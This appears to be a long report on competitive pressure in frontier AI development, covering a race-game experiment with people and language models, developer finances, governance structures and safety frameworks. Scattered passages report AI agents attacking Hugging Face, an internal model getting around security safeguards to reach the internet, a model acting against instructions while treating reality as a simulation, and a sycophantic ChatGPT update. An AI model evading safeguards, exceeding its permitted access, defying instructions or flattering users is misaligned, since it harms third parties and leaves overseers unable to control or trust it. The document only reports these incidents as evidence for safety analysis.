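Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5. Players also earned a small amount each round: 1 unit each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if they chose differently, 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, which makes nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, or each player won 50 if they tied.

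Only a winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback, which cost them everything they had earned in the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Someone who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine with a maximum of 60 percent therefore faced a 20 percent risk. These are the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round:

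| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | One Unsafe, one Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the other player does, and both players do slightly better if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. At 60 and 90 percent, players who stick to one choice are in an assurance game.

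Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but after the first round both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. The 10 percent group, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This was significantly more than the other groups, so people did respond to risk, but only weakly.

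The other findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so they are more likely to pick up chance patterns. The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For players at an average race position who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had chosen Unsafe (regression coefficient 0.607). That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

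This result is weaker in the type of regression the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. The odds are then only 1.3 times as high, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. That regression may understate the effect, since a pair's general level could itself result from the players copying each other early on.

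The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The p-value is 0.048 if the regression includes the player's first-round choice and 0.113 if it does not. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again. The paper's title therefore gives too much weight to one of its less certain results.

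### Which strategies win

To explain why players might copy each other, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the game with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe players never change their move. The other two types copy the opponent's last move after the first round. Conditionally Safe players start with Safe, while "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" players start with Unsafe.

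Always Unsafe becomes the most common strategy when the maximum risk is 10 percent. At 60 percent the most common is Conditionally Antisocial Safe, and at 90 percent it is Conditionally Safe. Always Safe never lasts, because an opponent can choose Unsafe once, choose Safe from then on, and win by half a step with little risk.

Conditionally Safe does well at 90 percent partly because of a quirk in the rules. Against an opponent who is always Unsafe, a player using this strategy finishes half a step behind, and so loses the prize but can't suffer a setback. That player keeps about 17 units on average, compared with 7 for one who stays level with the opponent. Coming second would not protect real companies from a rival's catastrophe.

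When players strongly imitate successful ones, the model predicts 99, 98 and 2 percent Unsafe play at the three risk levels. Its predictions come closer to the human results only if players give little weight to earnings and often try strategies at random. The model helps explain why copying an opponent can raise a player's earnings, but it predicts poorly how much risk people take.

### Language models in the same race

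A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reported how seven language models played the same game. Each model played against a copy of itself, while separate software tracked positions and payoffs. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for humans.

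The researchers published rates at each level of risk for five of the models, based on ten races per level:

| Player | Unsafe at 10% risk | Unsafe at 60% risk | Unsafe at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after round 1 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

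The other two models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which chose Unsafe 22 percent and 33 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. Judging by the earnings above, this is close to the best policy for both players together, though it is easier to reach when the opponent is a copy of the same model.

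People's play varied much more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns. Human players produced all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but its opponent's last move did little to predict its choices, whereas that move was the best predictor for people and for Claude Sonnet 5.

The wording of the prompt could affect a model's play more than the stated danger did. In some races, the researchers added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, using six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the seven models tested this way, two of which were not in the main comparison. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no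 relationship with Unsafe play.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as companies were added. These figures can't settle how the number of firms affects a race, a question on which formal models give different results, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

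When no executive was described, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). With the most risk-tolerant executives, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50 percent) than when it was leading (63 percent), probably because the leading companies were those that had already chosen Unsafe more often.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model that was not among the seven compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. It also chose Unsafe anywhere from never to about a third of the time, depending on the story the researchers used to present the same game. Five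 of the seven models compared with people were small, cheap versions, so more capable models may behave differently.

The results still suggest problems if companies let AI agents advise on releases or make the decisions. Executives differ in temperament, but many companies could end up consulting the same few models, and a shared bias towards speed would then affect all of them at once. A company could also get the advice it wanted, perhaps without realising it, by describing itself as bold. Before relying on an agent, a company would need to check that rewording the same facts doesn't change the agent's advice.

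### From the laboratory to the boardroom

The human experiment differs from a real AI race in ways that could push the results in either direction. The main prize was worth £2, and participants could earn a bonus of at most £5. Executives with fortunes and careers at stake might think harder about the danger or be much more eager to win. Participants also knew the exact odds of a setback, which no developer knows.

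In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Han and colleagues defended a similar assumption in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), arguing that the risks of racing to lead an area of AI fall more on individual developers and users than on everyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also suggests that many of the most severe risks may reach developers and their immediate users first. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was neither their developer nor an immediate user. The experiment leaves out such harm to third parties, so it may understate the problem in this respect.

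The experiment may overstate the problem because players could not talk, make binding promises or be fined. At the two higher risk levels, both players stood to gain by settling on Safe, and a short conversation might have been enough for some pairs to do so. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments test related mechanisms, such as commitments and monitoring.

Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one. The finding most likely to carry over outside the experiment is that people rush when their rivals do, because it fits a larger body of research. In repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, people often copy their opponent's last move. If executives do the same, they could copy both the shortcuts and the precautions they see other companies take.

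### Strategy games with officials and executives

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, includes much of what laboratory experiments leave out. Players sit around a table with cards and dice and can negotiate with each other. According to a description by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (*Intelligence Rising*), they play elected officials and their AI advisers in major states, and chief executives and their teams at leading technology firms, and try to act as those people would over the coming decades. The designers had held 30 events by the time they described an early version in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019).

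*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project supports the worry that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technologies.

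These games are useful for finding problems that a two-choice experiment can't include, such as companies having reasons to undermine an agreement between their own states. They are much weaker evidence of how often such problems would occur. The findings rest on the facilitators' recollections, and no comparison group played without competition. The designers also decided how fast AI would advance and how dangerous it would be. The game is a training workshop meant to let decision-makers experience the tensions of a competitive AI industry, so players could be expected to encounter them.

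## Revenue, investors and the pressure to release

In the formal models above, the reward for being first comes at the end of a race. Companies feel the pressure to be first much sooner, through their sales, investors and staff.

### Why a delay is expensive

Data centres take years to build, so a developer has to promise to pay for computing power long before it knows what its models will earn. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $67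 billion, slightly less than those payments alone.

OpenAI depends even more on outside money. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 it told investors to expect a computing bill of $856 billion, up from about $600 billion in February, and projected that it would burn through $278 billion in cash (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

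Both companies therefore need investors. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and expects to keep about $117 billion from the accompanying share sales. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list in 2027. Some funding arrives only as a company expands. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, so a slower build-out could have delayed the money.

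Investors pay for expected growth. In May they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 22 times its annualised revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. In November the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The offer price of $83 implies a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, again around 22 times annualised revenue.

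A developer has to keep its models competitive to keep growing. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent between the second and third quarters. That would be extraordinary in most industries, but Mowshowitz calls it disappointing and reports that prediction markets marked the company down by about 4 percent. Growth slowed partly because customers liked several of Anthropic's models less than OpenAI's newest one.

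A company that falls behind may also lose staff. Employees hold shares, so a lower valuation makes them poorer, and rivals offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Rushing can also drive staff away. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

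Google, by contrast, can pay for AI from its other businesses. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, mostly from advertising, and in February 2026 planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. Google can postpone a model without having to persuade anyone to fund the next one. It still has a reason to hurry, because chatbots compete with its search engine, which earns much of that revenue. Google also gains if its rival Anthropic succeeds, because it owns 13.4 percent of the company.

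### What six weeks could cost

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Its published figures allow a rough estimate of what such a delay could cost, on these assumptions:

- The launch slips by six weeks as well, and Anthropic never makes up the time.
- Existing models stay on sale, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, confirms.
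- The new generation comes with a rise in revenue equal to the rise between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was about $5.2 billion a quarter, or $400 million a week.
- Either half or all of this rise depends on the new model. Any remainder would have come anyway, from new customers for the existing ones.
- In the worst case, rivals also take a tenth of existing sales for six months.

| | New sales lost | Existing sales lost | Total |
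|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the rise depends on the new model | $1.2bn | none | $1.2bn |
| All of the rise depends on it | $2.4bn | none | $2.4bn |
| All of it, and rivals take a tenth of existing sales | $2.4bn | $3.4bn | $5.8bn |

The totals are between 2 and 9 percent of a year's sales at the third-quarter rate. The lost profit would be smaller, because serving fewer customers takes less computing power, but Anthropic would still owe an average of $8.2 billion under its contracts every six weeks. The estimate could easily be too low. If revenue kept growing by 45 percent a quarter, every figure in the table would be about three times as large for a launch three quarters later. If later generations were also delayed by six weeks, each delay would cause a similar loss.

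Anthropic could pay even the highest of these sums out of the money it has just raised, but its valuation could fall by much more. If investors began to expect slower growth and valued the company at 21 times annualised revenue instead of 22, it would be worth about $67 billion less, more than ten times the largest loss in the table. A developer that needed to raise money within months would then get less for each share it sold, so it would have to take this risk seriously.

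### Who could overrule the investors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted unusual legal structures to limit investors' power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty includes no rule for how much weight to give each. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to strike this balance, so members of the public cannot. The status mainly protects directors who choose to be cautious and does little to require caution.

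The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more definite powers. Its trustees, who are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect four of the company's seven directors and can remove them. The trust could stop a release only indirectly, by choosing directors who would. Its current members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a health charity, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

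The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that sells ChatGPT and can appoint and remove its directors. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the Foundation's safety and security committee can order a halt to a release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. On paper, the Foundation has more power over releases than Anthropic's trust does. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when these terms took effect, and the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so it too loses money if OpenAI falls behind.

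Anthropic's listing did not give its new shareholders control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. Amazon and Google also hold large stakes without votes. But shareholders can sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in shares. Investors can also now judge the company by its results every quarter. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that Anthropic would have to choose between its plans for innovation, perhaps at a loss, and the results that public investors want. However, the money from the listing means that Anthropic needn't please new investors soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading*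 (2026) reported that Amodei promised on the first day of trading that business pressure would not set the pace of development.

Neither Anthropic's trust nor the OpenAI Foundation is publicly known to have overruled a commercial decision under these arrangements. This is hard to interpret, because boards meet in private and managers may drop a plan that they expect the board to reject. The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board, under the company's earlier structure, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, including many who would soon be able to sell valuable shares, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute was not openly about a release, but it showed that a board with full legal control can lose to employees and investors who are prepared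 to leave.

Management has sometimes chosen to give up revenue. Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, and the government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said the designation could jeopardize billions of dollars in revenue. A federal court ruled the designation unlawful in August 2026.

### Evidence that haste has weakened safety work

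Some of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. In its account that May, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because users in trials liked the new version. OpenAI called this the wrong decision. The update's popularity in trials had outweighed the testers' warning, although nobody had described that warning as a safety problem at the time.

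The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which safeguards it requires at each level of capability. The new version let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with those conditions, OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

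Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. Google described the first version as experimental, but people were using it before outsiders had a safety report to examine.

Accounts of shortened testing rely more heavily on anonymous sources. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months previously. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the process, some of whom blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which could explain part of the change. But METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, said publicly that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model that month in a relatively short time and with limited methods.

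Older accounts describe the same pressure. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* quoted unnamed OpenAI employees who said the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had just left his job as joint head of an OpenAI safety team, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

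Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and the company may appear so often partly because its staff talked to reporters. The evidence shows that deadlines and competitors have influenced safety decisions, but not how often or whether the problem has grown. There was also evidence of a shift toward safety by late 2026, when Anthropic was transferring more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, according to Nolan.

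Karpf doubts that safety concerns outweigh commercial ambition even at Anthropic, saying Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." He also argues that money could undermine evaluators embedded in AI companies. If they earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn the same, their pay comes from people with a stake in it.

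### When caution pays

Customers do pay for some kinds of safety. Businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to want one that follows instructions. Anthropic, which has the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, also had the highest sales of the specialist AI developers in the third quarter, about two thirds more than OpenAI, so caution has evidently not ruined its business. But Anthropic's models are also among the most capable, so its sales can't show how much customers value its caution. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help.

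Some people harmed by AI products can hold the companies that release them legally liable. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and introduced them the following month. The timing suggests that the lawsuit, or the publicity around it, led the company to act sooner.

Liability has so far cost AI companies little compared with their revenue. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records a first payment of $450 million in August 2026. The whole settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The damages from a catastrophe, however, could exceed everything the company owned, which is the limit on liability that Askell and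 colleagues described.

Insurance could turn the distant and uncertain risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium, with a discount for careful developers. This works only if insurers can estimate the risk, and many doubt that they can. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that large insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A few specialists have entered the market. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers cover for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard. Such policies reward reliability in ordinary business use, but they are far too small to cover a catastrophe.

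### Anthropic's shares after the delay

When Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November 2026, he also asked for laws that would slow the whole industry. Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher and finished the day up 15.86 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). This looks like evidence that investors reward caution.

Several other things could explain the rise. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, and on Monday Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement on the subject. Tangermann (2026) treats this as the main cause in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*. The index provider MSCI was also due to add Anthropic to its indexes the next day, which obliges funds that track them to buy the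 shares. The stock was also recovering from a sell-off from $83 into the $70s. It had already gained 10.98 percent on Friday, before Amodei's announcement (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026).

Economists who study such events usually begin by subtracting the movement of the whole market. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent that Monday, which leaves about 14 percentage points to attribute to all the news about Anthropic. It isn't possible to separate the effects of the delay, the rumours and the index funds from one day's price. The delay's direct cost would be hard to detect in any case. The largest loss in the table above, $5.8 billion, is about a third of one percent of the company's value on Friday, and the shares had just moved 11 percent in a single session.

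The rise does show that the good news outweighed any fall the delay caused, so it counts against the idea that investors will always punish a company severely for slowing down. But this was a mild test, because Anthropic's current products stayed on sale, the company had just raised more than enough money to cover a year's bills, and the laws Amodei wanted would slow its rivals too. Some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful, much as a rival in Ding's model might interpret a safety warning. A stronger test would be a company short of cash that held back a finished model while its competitors kept selling theirs.

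## What one company can achieve alone

Most frontier developers have promised in their safety frameworks to hold back a model if they cannot make it safe enough. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their development, which gives some idea of what one developer can do while its rivals carry on.

### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm. The company tests each new model to see whether it has reached one. If it has, the model needs the safeguards listed in the framework, and managers decide whether those safeguards are good enough for training or release to go ahead.

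OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model at the High level removes obstacles that currently limit cyberattacks, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. A group of staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide.

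In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would slow development of its Astra models, which had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, The Deep View reported. The decision came eleven days after that finding, according to Forkast. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to read the models' reasoning during training and look for attempts to steal data or evade safeguards. This monitoring takes about a fifth of the computing power used to run the supervised models. If staff can't dismiss suspicious activity as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause it, TechSpot reports.

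OpenAI therefore made considerable sacrifices to follow its framework, and some of the new protections go beyond what the framework requires. But its agents had already attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI gave that attack as a second reason for slowing down, so the episode can't show whether the threshold alone would have been enough. The company also writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy, as OpenAI said in August it planned to do.

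### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that keeps to its safety framework while others ignore theirs may lose customers without making the public much safer. The three leading developers have all allowed for this. OpenAI can relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

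Anthropic justified this by arguing that its own contribution to the danger would by then be small. That is reasonable for misuse. If an attacker can already get help with a biological weapon from one unguarded model, a second adds little danger. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each misaligned system brings its own chance of an accident. If two developers' systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the second raises the chance that at least one of them does so from 10 to 19 percent.

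These clauses resemble the conditional strategies in the laboratory race, where players copied their opponent's last move. Each player there had only one opponent, but with ten developers, the least careful one could give all the others grounds to relax.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and it has promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the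 risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic stopping training wouldn't help anyone. The company also gave practical reasons: its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements by itself. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought Anthropic was simply showing that it was "open for business".

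The argument about rivals is sound in a prisoner's dilemma, but Kaplan's version of it seems too strong. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. The change also made Anthropic's behaviour harder for its rivals to predict. That matters in an assurance game, because a standing commitment builds more confidence than case-by-case decisions. Anthropic's commitment was never very firm, though, because the company could delete it.

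Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the change among nine criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Calvin also objected that Anthropic had supplemented the policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules for models used only inside the company. This gap could matter a great deal, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

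### The race to the top

Anthropic's case for building frontier models at all is that a careful company can raise standards across the industry. This is the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, and he rejects the reading that it means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The argument has four premises:

1. A company can show by example that safe practices are possible.
2. Recruits, customers and the media reward a company for adopting them.
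3. Rivals then copy the practices.
4. Rivals feel more pressure to copy a company that is in the lead.

Anthropic has shown that some precautions are practical. Its safeguards withstood FAR.AI's attacks on a model that was selling well, and Amodei says the company has blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. But it has not shown that anyone can control much more capable systems. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model had taken real-world actions against instructions while continuing to treat its environment as a simulation, as it had from the start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

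The evidence that safety brings rewards comes mainly from Amodei's account, mentioned earlier, of recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He claims only that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other employers to overestimate how much safety matters to recruits. Safety concerns also drive people away. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that a departing researcher had accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Outsiders mostly see a company's reputation for safety, so they may reward that reputation even when the company's practices fall short of it.

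Rivals do seem to copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to review what had gone wrong. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly critical essay, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Pressure from governments and the public could explain part of this, though. Leniency can also spread, and by April 2025 all three companies had published a clause that let them do less on safety if their rivals did less.

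Public agreement is much easier to get than action that requires sacrifice. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). OpenAI suspended training two weeks later, but only after a security failure of its own.

Amodei bases his claim that leading strengthens the effect on his own experience. He wrote to Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He also concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not leading, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Anthropic had gone further after a White House agreement on AI, when it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

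Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety and the other towards superintelligence. Leading reduces risk only if rivals copy more safety practices from a leader than they would from a close second, and if that extra safety outweighs the time everyone loses as the race speeds up. Nobody has measured either quantity. The evidence gives decent support to having a careful company near the front, where recruits and competitors notice it, but little support to having that company push the frontier forward.

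### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. It paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold. Anthropic also paused some training that summer after its own incidents. Some people in the industry credited *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, for the pauses. The statement now has 1,386 signatories.

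In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). An internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

These pauses show that a company competing for investors can temporarily stop its most valuable work. But both followed a security failure, when continuing would also have had obvious downsides. A company that sees no sign of trouble has less reason to stop and will find the expense harder to justify to investors.

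In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI complained that it had accepted the disadvantages of delaying without knowing what its rivals were doing. Such uncertainty can keep labs racing in an assurance game. Outsiders can see which models a company releases but can't easily tell whether it is training new ones. OpenAI's rivals might have been holding back too, or using the time to catch up.

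One company can let outsiders check its own work, but it can't make its rivals disclose what they are doing. In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan: embedded evaluators, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with them. The other two steps need partners. Letting evaluators in probably sets a developer back much less than a long pause does, and it gives rivals better grounds for slowing down themselves. It helps OpenAI only if Anthropic's evaluators can tell outsiders what they find, and OpenAI would still learn nothing about Google or xAI.

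### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei stressed that no security incident prompted Anthropic's training delay in November. The delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, which will now start in January at the earliest. Besides moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, Anthropic began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Parekh notes that it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

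Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario that Gan used. The model simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research, and forecasters can use it to compare when dangerous capabilities would arrive with and without a particular measure. The inputs are very uncertain, so the project reports the median of a wide range of results.

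The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still improve their methods and run smaller experiments, with existing Claude models helping them. A loss of 2 to 3 days out of 42 is about 5 to 7 percent of the effect of a complete halt of the same length, assuming that halt would lose the full six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

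The 14-day wait could achieve more, because Anthropic would repeat it with each new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence. The other estimates in this table are Lifland's and assume the wait applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

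| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
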